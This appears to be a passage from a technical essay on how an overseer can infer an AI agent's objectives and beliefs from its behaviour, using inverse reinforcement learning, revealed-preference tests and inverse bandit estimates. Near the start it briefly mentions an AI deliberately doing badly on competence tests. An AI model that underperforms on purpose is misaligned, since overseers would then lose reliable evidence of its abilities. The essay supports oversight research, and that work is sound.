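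A better reply to the theorem is that people infer one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data. The theorem is therefore a reason to state one's assumptions about competence, but it doesn't show how weak those assumptions can be.

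An overseer may also be able to look at how the agent reached its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Her opponent, Bob, is betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls. She may want money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, in which case she estimates her chance from how confidently he bets and calls if it is below a half. Both explanations fit her call, but they involve different algorithms.

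A record of Alice's questions could help, because it might show whether she had looked up the odds or studied Bob's past games. It would not settle the matter, since a player who wants to win also has reason to study Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an inference from reading the algorithm works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance.

An overseer can also test an AI's competence directly by setting it tasks with a known score. The results give some support to the assumption that the AI plans equally well on other tasks. The assumption would be wrong if the AI deliberately did badly on the tests, or if it was good at the scored tasks but poor at the ones that mattered.

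### Small errors in the assumed model

Any assumption about how an agent plans will be slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much this matters for the usual models of behaviour, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. They found that these models are robust to some kinds of error but very sensitive to others. Even a mild error in the discount factor, or in the assumed chances of moving from one state to another, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the reward by how much worse an agent could do by optimising the wrong one, because rewards with similar numerical values can lead to quite different behaviour.

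This can happen when large rewards cancel each other. Suppose the release agent gains 900 when it starts a test and loses 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two are worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the agent's decision to test depends on much smaller payoffs. An overseer who knows both amounts but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates a net loss of 10. If the overseer then sees the agent run the test, they will conclude that the agent gains at least 10 from testing in some other way. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, the careful agent's total gain from testing was 0.125.

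Errors about probabilities have a similar effect. The last section described an agent that gains 100 when a test flags an update and loses 100.2 when one passes. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the agent loses an average of 0.1 per test. An overseer who thinks tests flag 51 per cent of updates would instead calculate an average gain of about 1.9, so a mistake of one percentage point makes a small loss look like a substantial reward for testing.

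These rewards are extreme, and Skalse and Abate warn about what can happen, not what usually does. An overseer with good grounds for ruling out huge offsetting rewards has less reason to worry. But a good fit to the record doesn't provide those grounds, since the wrong reward in these examples fits perfectly under the wrong assumption.

Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, which found that mistaken models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that these errors shrink as the models improve. Other researchers have tried to learn the model from data before inferring the reward, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also mention work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options an agent had. This mistake can be catastrophic in some cases, which is another reason to log those options.

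### Recovering rewards, beliefs and patience together

Rawat and Rust explain in their 2026 survey that behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor because there are too many unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, a complete description of the agent's behaviour contains 20 independent numbers, since the probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to one. The reward function has 30 entries, and the agent's beliefs about which state follows each action have 300. More observations make the estimates of the 20 numbers more precise but don't provide any additional numbers.

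Researchers therefore make assumptions. The most common assumption about beliefs is rational expectations, which means that the agent's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so an observer can estimate those probabilities from data. Many studies also take the discount factor as given, although others have shown that the data can identify it under rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. In the release example, an overseer who knows that 40 per cent of updates are flawed and assumes rational expectations would set x to 0.4 and then classify the pessimistic agent as careful.

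Even if we know an AI's beliefs and patience, each state has one more unknown reward than its behaviour can determine. Economists often fix this by assuming that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. We do the same when we set the reward for holding to 0. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give false predictions when circumstances change. Our anchor would be wrong for the earlier agent that got 10 whenever an update was flawed, since it would get 10 for holding a flawed update.

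When the reward is known, observers can infer beliefs from behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players, in which the researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form of the beliefs, they could estimate how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. An overseer could infer an AI's beliefs this way only on tasks where the AI's objective is known.

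Observing the agent under different conditions also helps. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it in two environments whose transition probabilities differ enough. Rawat and Rust also cite a result that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. These results depend on assumptions, including that the reward stays the same while the conditions change. Some questions about what the agent will do don't require full identification, because every combination of rewards and beliefs that fits the record leads to the same prediction.

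### A walk past an acceptable food truck

People often infer beliefs and desires together from very little behaviour. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of how they do this, which used short animations of a hungry student on a campus. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spaces, so at least one truck is always absent. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one.

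People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far space. The Mexican truck never appeared in the animation, so they could not have inferred his preference for it from what he walked towards or ended up with.

The researchers made 78 scenarios by varying the layout, the trucks present, the starting point and the path, and analysed the 73 that were consistent with a rational student. Sixteen people rated how much the student wanted each truck on a seven-point scale, and how likely he had thought it was that the far space held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

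The researchers then built a model that makes the same judgements. It treats the student as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent cannot see the whole state and acts on its beliefs about it. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and usually picks the action with the highest expected utility. Each step lowers his utility by the same small amount. The model starts with a roughly even spread of probability over many combinations of desires and initial beliefs, calculates how likely the observed path is under each one, and applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each combination given that path.

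To find out which parts of the model mattered, the researchers compared it with three simpler ones. These are the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based only on his movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

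Removing uncertainty or walking costs from the model made it worse at predicting judgements about both desires and beliefs. The movement rule, which had ten weights fitted to the ratings, predicted judgements about beliefs about as well as the full model did, but it was the worst of all at predicting judgements about desires. An overseer who wants to infer only an agent's objective therefore still has to model the agent's beliefs and costs.

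The correlations measure agreement with human judges rather than accuracy, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires to infer. The experiment supports a claim about how people reason, but the case for trusting that reasoning has to come from its logic.

The logic is sound for the order of his preferences. By returning to the Korean truck when the Lebanese one was in front of him, the student revealed that he preferred Korean to Lebanese. The only discovery that could have made the detour worthwhile was the Mexican truck. If p is the probability he gave to finding it, and c is the expected cost of the extra walking, then

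p × (utility of Mexican − utility of Korean) ≥ c

The left side must be positive, so he preferred Mexican to Korean, but it is again the product of a belief and a payoff. If c is 0.2, he may have been 80 per cent sure of finding the Mexican truck and liked it better by 0.25, or only 10 per cent sure and liked it better by 2. We can infer the order of all three preferences from his path, but we can't separate how strongly he preferred Mexican from how confident he was of finding it. The model's precise estimates of that strength and confidence depend partly on the range of desires and beliefs it started with.

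Even the order depends on several assumptions. The observer has to know which trucks might be in the far space, what the student can see from each point, and that he wants lunch. A student who wanted some exercise, or hoped to meet a friend behind the building, could have taken the same path. The model also assumes that his desires stay constant during the walk and that he doesn't take long detours for no reason. An overseer reading an AI's log needs the same kinds of facts, above all what the agent thought a search might return and what else it could have been looking for.

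In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told people the student's preferences and asked them to work out from his path where each of three food carts was. Across 19 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.91. As with the tennis players, knowing what someone wanted let people work out something else from his behaviour, in this case what he had seen.

### A forager with mistaken beliefs

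A longer record can sometimes identify the strengths as well. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried to recover the beliefs, rewards and costs of a simulated animal that was rational but misinformed. The animal could visit two boxes in which food appeared and disappeared at random. Each box displayed a colour that hinted at whether food was inside. The food gave a reward of 1 and resting between the boxes gave 0.2, while opening a box cost 0.3 and each move cost 0.2.

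The animal was wrong about how the boxes worked. It believed food appeared with a probability of 0.2 per step in the first box and 0.15 in the second, but the true probabilities were 0.15 and 0.1. It also thought that food disappeared about twice as fast as it really did, and that the colours were more reliable than they were.

The researchers' method starts with a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs. It uses the guess to estimate what the animal believed at each moment, then adjusts the guess so that the animal's actions become more likely under it. Repeating these two steps never makes the fit worse, but the method may stop at an explanation that fits better than similar ones without being the best overall. Wu and colleagues report that it recovered the animal's mistaken assumptions about the boxes as well as its rewards and costs.

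The method works because the same few numbers have to explain many decisions. If the animal thinks food reappears quickly, it will return to an empty box sooner, and how a colour changes its plans depends on how long it has been away. A different travel cost would change its choices in another way. The researchers also fixed the value of food at 1 whenever the animal found it, which removes much of the freedom to assign different payoffs to different states. The pessimistic release agent could imitate the careful one only because its payoffs differed between the sound and flawed states by the right amount.

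The researchers had advantages that an overseer may lack. They knew the structure of the task, knew that the animal understood it too, and saw every colour the animal saw. They also generated the behaviour from the same kind of model they then fitted, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate's results suggest caution in that case.

### Making beliefs known and reporting what remains

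The most direct remedy is to give the agent the information its beliefs depend on. Suppose the overseer draws an update at random from a pool in which 40 per cent are flawed, tells the agent so, and turns the test off. If the agent believes this, x is 0.4. The careful agent then holds the update, because releasing it has an expected value of −1. The formerly pessimistic agent releases it, because for that agent the expected value is 1. Replacing the agents' priors therefore lets the overseer tell them apart, which extra evidence about a particular update could not do.

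This depends on the agent accepting what it is told. The overseer can check by offering it two bets with the same prize. One pays if the update is flawed, and the other pays with 60 per cent probability either way. An agent that believes x is 0.4 does better with the second bet, and one that still believes x is 0.8 does better with the first. The overseer needs to know that the agent wants the prize equally whether or not the update is flawed, but not how much it wants it.

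Adding a fixed amount to the payoff in one state can also separate beliefs from payoffs. If each release of a sound update earned an extra 2, an untested release would be worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.6 = 0.2 to the careful agent at x = 0.4 and 0.2 × 5 − 1.6 = −0.6 to the pessimistic one at x = 0.8. The careful agent would now release and the pessimistic one would hold. Doubling every payoff would leave the agents indistinguishable because it doubles both agents' products. The difficulty with adding a fixed amount is finding a reward whose value to the agent the overseer already knows.

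When none of this is possible, the overseer should report the combinations of beliefs and payoffs that fit, instead of one estimate of each. The agents in the first table switch from releasing to holding at a likelihood ratio of 0.375, so the penalty divided by the reward, multiplied by the prior odds of a flaw, x/(1 − x), must equal 1/0.375, or about 2.7. If the overseer is confident that x was between 0.3 and 0.5, it can conclude that the penalty was between 2.7 times the reward (at x = 0.5) and 6.2 times the reward (at x = 0.3). This rules out the bold objective, under which the penalty equals the reward, because the agent would have had to believe that about 73 per cent of updates were flawed.

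## Testing whether a stated objective could have produced the record

An AI's developers have often stated what objective it is supposed to have. An overseer can then check whether a rational agent with that objective could have produced the record, without considering rival objectives. This takes less knowledge than working out the objective from scratch. For some of the tests below, the overseer needs to know neither the agent's prior nor what it learned along the way.

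### Choices that look foolish afterwards

de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, give the example of a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she completes both rounds, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones:

| Conditions | Never invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
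| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose she invests once and then pulls back. She may still be competent, even though never investing would have been better in both conditions. She may have begun by thinking that good conditions were 80 per cent likely, which made investing twice worth 1.2. If bad news then lowered that probability to 10 per cent, carrying on was worth −1.6 and pulling back −1, so each choice was right given what she believed at the time. News that arrives partway through a long test can likewise explain why an agent abandons it, even if the agent does not discount hyperbolically.

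de Oliveira and Lamba call a sequence of choices rationalisable if some prior and some flow of information would lead an expected-utility maximiser to make those choices with positive probability. The analyst knows the payoff of every sequence in every state, but not what the agent believed or learned. All three of the executive's possible sequences are rationalisable, so nothing she does on one occasion could count against those payoffs.

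### One deviation that works whatever the agent knew

In their second example, a firm must choose between technologies X and Y. The right choice pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait before choosing, which multiplies its payoff by a discount factor β.

If the firm waits, it can get at most 5β. Choosing either technology immediately guarantees at least 3, so waiting makes no sense when β is below 0.6. Tossing a coin between them has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, so waiting makes no sense even when β is between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.8 or above, 5β is at least 4, so waiting makes sense for a firm that initially considers each technology equally likely to be right and expects to learn the answer while it waits.

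The coin toss is an example of a deviation rule, which replaces each sequence the agent might have planned with another sequence or a lottery over sequences. The rule must not depend on anything the agent would decide later. The firm would always earn more by choosing now whatever it would choose after waiting, but it cannot do this because it does not yet know what it would choose. Similarly, the executive cannot stay out only when she is going to pull back. She would have to stay out every time, including when she would have gone on to earn 2.

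de Oliveira and Lamba's main theorem is that a sequence a is not rationalisable exactly when a single deviation rule D meets two conditions:

u(D(a), ω) > u(a, ω) in every state ω

u(D(b), ω) ≥ u(b, ω) for every sequence b, in every state ω

Here u(a, ω) is the payoff from sequence a in state ω, and D(a) is what the rule substitutes for a. In every state, the rule raises the payoff from the observed sequence and never lowers the payoff from any other sequence the agent might have chosen.

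One half of the proof shows that no plan that sometimes leads to a can be optimal. An agent can apply such a rule to any plan, since the rule doesn't depend on later events, and gains whenever the plan would have led to a. The other half extends an older result about single decisions, due to Abraham Wald and David Pearce, that an action is not best at any belief exactly when some mixture of other actions beats it in every state.

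Because of the theorem, the overseer does not have to search through every possible flow of information. To show that the stated objective could have led to the record, the overseer needs only one plausible account of what the agent learned. A single deviation rule shows that it could not have, and a computer can find such a rule, if one exists, by solving a linear program.

An overseer who does not know the discount factor β, which earlier sections took as known, can also use the result to find a lower limit for it. If a firm with these payoffs is rational and waits, its β must be at least 0.8, so waiting reduces its payoff by at most a fifth.

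### What many agents' choices add

The choices of many executives can be evidence against the payoffs in the table, though those of a single executive cannot. A firm that invests and then pulls back ends up 1 worse off than if it had never invested, while a firm that carries on ends up at most 2 better off. If a share s of the firms that invest then pull back, investing is worthwhile on average only if 2(1 − s) ≥ s, so no more than two-thirds of them can pull back.

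The share of firms that pull back can be as high as two-thirds. Suppose the firms start with even odds of good conditions and learn nothing before they invest. A third of them then learn that conditions are good and carry on. The others now have a one-in-four chance of good conditions, which makes carrying on worth −1, the same as pulling back.

A similar limit applies to the share of firms that wait and then choose X. At β = 0.9, a firm with even odds expects 4 from choosing at once. After waiting, the right choice pays 4.5 and the wrong one 2.7, so waiting is worthwhile only if the firm will be right at least 72 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such firms, X is right for 50, and at most 28 of the others can choose it by mistake, so at most 78 per cent can wait and then choose X. Other starting beliefs give a lower figure. The general limit is 3 − 2/β.

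This limit does not apply to waiting itself, since every firm may rationally wait once β reaches 0.8, provided that enough of them then choose Y. But if 90 per cent of firms wait and then choose X, β must be at least 2/(3 − 0.9), or about 0.95. The overseer learns more about the cost of delay from the share of firms that wait and then choose X than from one firm's decision to wait.

These limits assume that the agents' information is independent. If every executive reads the same optimistic forecast and later the same profit warning, all of them may invest and then pull back. The independence assumption is a serious restriction for an overseer with logs from a thousand copies of one AI agent. If the copies all read the same documentation, their choices may amount to little more than one observation, and the overseer can safely use only the theorem about single sequences.

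### When the agent must ask to find out

In de Oliveira and Lamba's model, the agent receives the same information whatever it does. But an agent that asks questions gets an answer only if it asks. Someone who applied their theorem to such an agent would judge almost any question that takes time or resources to be a mistake, because in the model the agent would learn the answer without asking.

*Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the theorem to information that depends on the agent's actions. In its example, an agent chooses left, centre or right in each of two periods. Left always gives a payoff of 0. Centre gives 1 in one state and right gives 1 in the other. Suppose the agent chooses left and then centre. If its information did not depend on its choices, it would have raised its expected payoff in either state by tossing a coin between centre and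 right in the first period.

But choosing left may reveal to the agent which state it is in. If so, the agent earns nothing in the first period and 1 in the second. If it considers both states equally likely and never chooses left, it has to guess in both periods, and it also expects to earn 1 in total, 0.5 from each guess. Choosing left first is therefore one of its best plans. Similarly, reading a file often earns an agent nothing except through what it does next.

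To refute an objective in this setting, the overseer needs a deviation that improves on the record even if the agent stops receiving useful information once it deviates. Fewer records fail this stricter test, but some still do. Suppose the release agent gives up 0.6 in payoff to run a test, and the overseer wants to know whether its objective could be the bold one:

| Bold objective | Update is sound | Update is flawed |
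|---|---|---|
| Test, then do the right thing | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Toss a coin between releasing and holding | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A rational bold agent would not pay 0.6 for any test, whatever its prior and however accurate the test, because the coin toss is better in both states and the agent needs no further information to carry it out. The careful objective could have produced the record, because a careful agent at x = 0.2 expects 0 from either action and would pay up to 0.8 for a perfect test. The reversed objective could have produced it for the same reason. As the pessimistic agent showed, an overseer who doesn't know the agent's prior cannot determine its payoffs, but the overseer can still rule some out.

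de Oliveira and Lamba note that nobody has yet extended their results about populations in the same way.

### Records that leave out which updates were flawed

An overseer may know how often the agent released updates but not which ones were flawed. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) studies records of this kind, such as how often a judge grants bail overall when nobody knows which defendants would have reoffended. It identifies which combinations of objective and prior could have produced the observed frequencies.

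With two states the calculation is simple. Each action is best over some range of beliefs, and the agent's beliefs must average out to its prior. The prior must therefore lie between the average of the lower ends of those ranges and the average of the upper ends, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. For an agent that releases 90 per cent of updates, the limits are:

| Objective | Releases when x is | Holds when x is | Priors that fit |
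|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Bold | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reversed | 0.2 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.18 to 0.92 |

If 30 per cent of updates are flawed and the agent knows this, its objective cannot be the careful one. The agent held 10 of every 100 updates and released the other 90. Even if all 10 it held were flawed, 20 of the 90 it released were also flawed, which is about 22 per cent and more than the 20 per cent a careful agent accepts at most.

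The bold and reversed objectives could both have produced the record, but inspecting the held updates could distinguish them. If nearly all of those updates were flawed, the objective could not be the reversed one, because a reversed agent holds only updates that it thinks are probably sound.

Doval and colleagues also give a short list of inequalities for problems with three states. With four or more states, a record that violates any of these inequalities still rules out the objective, but a record can satisfy them all even though the objective could not have produced it.

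Sometimes the overseer does not know the size of the payoffs either, but can compare two agents that saw the same evidence. Deb and Renou (2021) consider agents who all want to match their action to the state but may differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake. Suppose one agent releases update A and holds update B, while another does the opposite. If each agent has a fixed threshold, A must look safer than B to the first and less safe than B to the second. The same evidence cannot support both rankings, so at least one agent does not fit Deb and Renou's description.

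Deb and Renou use this to look for discrimination. In their example, two employers read the same job applications and make opposite decisions about one man and one woman. No single pair of thresholds explains all their decisions, but separate pairs explain their decisions about men and about women, which suggests that at least one employer applies different standards to men and women. An overseer could similarly compare an AI with a trusted system to see whether the AI treats security patches differently from ordinary updates. Both must have seen the same evidence, because any set of choices is possible if each may have private information.

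### Switching actions and swapping information

If the overseer does know which updates were flawed, it can run a stronger test. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) considers an analyst who sees how often an agent takes each action in each state, across several decision problems. The analyst knows the agent's payoffs and prior, but not what the agent learned or what learning cost. Lipnowski and Ravid showed that knowing only the costs would rule out almost nothing. Some cost of information explains the data exactly when two conditions hold.

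The first condition is "no improving action switches". It requires that, over all the occasions when the agent took an action a, no other action b would have paid more on average:

Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(b, ω)

P(a, ω) is how often the agent took action a when the state was ω. Suppose that out of 100 updates, the release agent releases 45 sound and 5 flawed ones, and holds 15 sound and 35 flawed ones. Under the careful objective, the releases earn 45 − 20 = 25, whereas holding those updates would have earned 0. Releasing the 50 held updates would have lost 125. The record therefore passes under the careful objective. It also passes under the bold objective, but it fails under the reversed objective because holding the 50 released updates would have earned 25 instead of 0.

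The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", concerns how the agent divides its effort between problems. Suppose an agent answers two kinds of question, each with two equally likely answers, and a wrong answer pays nothing. It is right 90 per cent of the time when a right answer pays 1, and 60 per cent of the time when a right answer pays 10. Before costs, it earns 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 on average from one question of each kind. If the two levels of accuracy were swapped, it would earn 0.6 + 9 = 9.6.

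Swapping the two accuracies would not change the agent's total cost, because it would still acquire the same two amounts of information. Let K be the extra cost of being 90 per cent accurate instead of 60 per cent. The agent chose 90 per cent for the first kind of question, where the higher accuracy was worth only 0.3 more, so K can be at most 0.3. It chose 60 per cent for the second kind, where the higher accuracy was worth 3 more, so K must also be at least 3, and no cost of information meets both requirements.

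If the agent had instead been 60 per cent accurate on the first kind and 90 per cent on the second, the record would have passed, and the overseer would have learned that K lies between 0.3 and 3. With more than two problems, the condition also covers longer cycles, in which each problem's information moves to the next.

People often pass both tests. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer raised their chance of winning a cash prize by between 5 and 95 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent as the reward rose from 5 to 95 points, and the results passed both tests.

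Those results failed a third, stricter condition, which applies when attention takes no effort up to a fixed limit. People were 71 per cent accurate when the reward was 40, but less accurate when it was 5. If the higher accuracy had taken no extra effort, they should have been as accurate for the smaller reward. Caplin and colleagues also mention a machine-learning system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose predictions passed the first two conditions but failed the third. An overseer who assumed that an AI's attention took no effort up to some limit might therefore reject an objective only because the AI had saved effort.

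### The link to Afriat's shoppers

Caplin and Dean's second condition is closely related to Afriat's test for a list of purchases. Afriat's analyst knows the prices and looks for a utility function. Caplin and Dean's analyst knows the utility function and looks for the "price" of information. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) make the connection exact by treating information as the good that the agent buys, with a more informative signal counting as a larger bundle. The attention condition then amounts to finding a cost c_k for the information used in each problem k such that, for every pair of problems j and k,

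c_j − c_k ≥ λ_k [J_k(j) − J_k(k)]

J_k(j) is the expected payoff in problem k from using the information the agent acquired in problem j. These are Afriat's inequalities with every multiplier λ_k set to the same number. In Afriat's original test the multipliers can differ, and each represents how much an extra unit of money is worth to the shopper on that occasion.

Letting the multipliers differ makes the test weaker, so a record that fails the standard version may pass. For the agent above, the inequalities require K to be at most 0.3λ₁ and at least 3λ₂, and they have a solution if λ₁ is at least ten times λ₂. The agent would then care at least as much about a right answer of the first kind as about one of the second, whatever the official rewards are. The overseer therefore learns from both the failure and how far the weights would have to change to remove it.

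### What to conclude from a pass or a failure

If the record passes, the stated objective is possible, but other objectives may be possible too. The record of 45 sound releases and 5 flawed ones fits both the careful and the bold objective. A pass is even weaker evidence if almost any record would have passed, as with a single executive's choices. An overseer should therefore work out in advance which records would fail.

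If the record fails the test, at least one assumption is wrong. The agent may have a different objective, or it may pursue the stated one irrationally, for example by misreading evidence or wasting effort on unimportant questions. The overseer's model of the payoffs may also leave out an action or a downside. The agent that did worse on the questions with the higher reward may not have been trying to answer them correctly, or it may have divided its effort badly. Those questions may also have been harder, so the same accuracy would have taken more effort. Before suspecting the objective, the overseer could give the agent both kinds of question at the same reward to see which it finds harder.

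The overseer may also have misjudged the agent's attitude to risk. de Oliveira and Lamba prove that a more risk-averse agent can rationally make every sequence of choices that a less risk-averse one can, and sometimes others. Suppose the waiting firm's utility is the square root of its payoff. The coin toss then has an expected utility of (√5 + √3)/2, or about 1.98, and waiting has an expected utility of at most √(5β). Waiting can now be rational when β is as low as about 0.79, compared with 0.8 before. An overseer unsure about the agent's attitude to risk should therefore test the most risk-averse version of the objective that seems plausible. If that version cannot explain a sequence of choices, neither can the less risk-averse versions.

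## Estimating the strength of preferences from how an AI learns

Even when an agent's record passes every test of a stated objective, an observer may still not know how strongly the agent prefers one course of action to another. This is hardest to judge once the agent has learned its job, because it then does the same thing every time. While the agent is still learning, an observer can use when it gives up an inferior option to estimate how much worse that option is.

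### The inverse bandit problem

The slot machine with two levers is a small example of a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of learning by trial and error. In each round, an agent picks one of several options whose average rewards are unknown. Guo and colleagues study what they call the inverse bandit problem, in which an observer sees the agent's choices but none of the rewards, and tries to work out the average reward of every option. Adding the same amount to every reward would not change the agent's choices, so the observer can find only the gaps, meaning how far each option falls short of the best one.

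Ranking the options is fairly easy, because a good learner picks the better ones more often. Estimating the gaps is harder, and no method does it well for an option that the agent rarely tries. Suppose each try either succeeds or fails, and let n be the expected number of tries of some inferior option. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any learner and any method of estimation, in at least one of two very similar situations

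expected error ≥ (1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

The two situations differ only in the average reward of that option, by about 0.3/√n, or 0.03 with 100 tries. Luck can easily move the average of 100 successes and failures by 0.05, so the agent's results would look much the same in both situations. Its choices depend only on those results, so an observer can't tell the situations apart any better from the choices than from the results. An estimate that is close to the truth in one situation will therefore often be wrong in the other. The bound holds even for an observer who also sees every reward.

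A longer record lowers the bound, but slowly, because good learners soon choose inferior options only rarely. They typically try each one a number of times proportional to the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) point out in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* that the bound then falls only as 1/√(log T). Going from 10,000 rounds to a million lowers it by less than a fifth.

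### Reading a gap from the moment an agent gives up

An elimination learner tries all its options in turn and drops an option once it looks clearly worse than the best. For each option, it tracks the average reward and a confidence width, which is a margin for how far that average might be from the true value. After t tries of each option, the usual width is √(2 ln T / t). The learner drops an option when its average falls below the best average by at least twice the width.

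The difference between the two averages was less than twice the width just before the last try but not just after it, so it must have been almost exactly twice the width. Guo and colleagues take this as their estimate of the gap. If an agent drops an option after 200 tries in a run of 10,000 rounds, the width is √(2 × 9.21/200), or about 0.30, and the gap is about 0.61. If it drops the option after 2,000 tries, the width is about 0.096 and the gap about 0.19. When each try either succeeds or fails, chance variation in the agent's results would typically shift the first estimate of the gap by up to 0.05 and the second by up to 0.016.

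This can separate the careful and bold objectives. Suppose the release agent does not know how often updates are flawed, and learns from experience which of three procedures works best. As before, 30 in 100 updates are flawed and the imperfect test is free. Setting each gap equal to twice the width, and ignoring luck, gives the number of tries before a learner drops each procedure:

| Procedure | Careful: average payoff | Careful: tries before dropping | Bold: average payoff | Bold: tries before dropping |
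|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then release what passes | 0.44 | Never drops it | 0.53 | Never drops it |
| Release without testing | −0.50 | 83 | 0.40 | 4,360 |
| Hold without testing | 0 | 381 | 0 | 262 |

Both agents eventually learn the same behavior, which is to test every update and release those that pass, but the careful agent stops releasing untested updates about fifty times sooner than the bold one.

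An upper-confidence learner, another common type, never drops an option outright. In each round, it picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and confidence width, which is larger for options it has tried less. When it tries an inferior option for the last time and then returns to the best one, the sums for the two options must be nearly equal, so the gap between their average rewards is roughly the difference between their widths. If by then it has tried the inferior option 50 times and the best one 5,000 times, the widths are 0.61 and 0.06, so the gap is about 0.55.

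Guo and colleagues prove that, for both learners, the error of these estimates is close to their lower bound. An observer who saw all the rewards and averaged them would do only slightly better.

### Simulations and a test on batteries

Guo and colleagues simulated an upper-confidence learner choosing between two options with average rewards of 1 and 0.5. They ran the simulation 100 times, in runs of 500 to 5,000 rounds, and varied how much the learner explored. When the learner explored more, its regret was higher and the observer's estimates were better. Doubling the regret roughly halved the average squared error, however much the learner explored. In a version with four options, the observer made the largest errors about the worst options, because the learner had tried them least.

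The battery experiment started from real data on how many charging cycles a battery survives under different charging methods. Average lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles at high temperatures, but only from 901 to 962 at low ones. Guo and colleagues fitted a distribution of lifetimes to each method and simulated 250 searches for the best one. With 20 methods at high temperatures, the observer's estimates of the lifetimes improved as the search went on. One method had a similar lifetime at both temperatures, but the observer estimated it more accurately at low ones, where it was closer to the best and the learner tried it more.

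*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes a similar trade-off for a robot that helps a person who is still learning. A better learner does not always make a better team with the robot, because the robot can learn more about the person's preferences from some strategies that do badly alone.

### Knowing how the agent learns

All these estimates depend on knowing the learning algorithm. Suppose an agent picks options at random for the first 464 of 10,000 rounds, then commits to whichever has done best. This "explore-then-commit" algorithm also has low regret, but it explores each option about equally often whether the gap is 0.6 or 0.06. The observer therefore learns which option the agent judged best but nothing about how much better it was. Watching many independent copies would help a little, since more of them would commit to the wrong option if the gap were small.

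Efficient learners try an inferior option roughly C × ln T / gap² times, but C varies between learners and between options. An observer who knows only that the agent is an efficient learner must therefore guess C to estimate the gap from the number of tries. Guo and colleagues show that an estimate based on a single guess at C has a substantial error however long the record is.

An overseer who knows the type of learner but not its settings can also misjudge the gap. In a run of 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.21, but one of the more exploratory elimination learners that Guo and colleagues consider uses 36 instead. If this learner drops an option after 2,000 tries, the gap is about 0.38, twice the earlier figure. If it dropped one after 200 tries, the gap would have to be 1.2, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the overseer could rule out these settings.

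When the observer doesn't know the constant that sets the widths, the same method still gives the gaps up to one common scale. An option that the agent drops after 200 tries has a gap about 3.2 times as large as one it drops after 2,000, whatever the constant. This is enough to tell the careful agent from the bold one. If releasing a sound update pays 1, releasing a flawed one costs c and holding pays 0, then the gap for untested releases divided by the gap for holding is

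(27c − 14)/(56 − 3c)

The careful agent's tries give a ratio of about 2.1, so c is about 4. The bold agent's tries give about 0.25, so c is about 1.

### Learners that choose at random

Many learners randomise their choices throughout. Thompson sampling, for example, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Petriconi and colleagues study a family of learners that approximate this rule. Such a learner picks option a with probability

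q_a = v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a)

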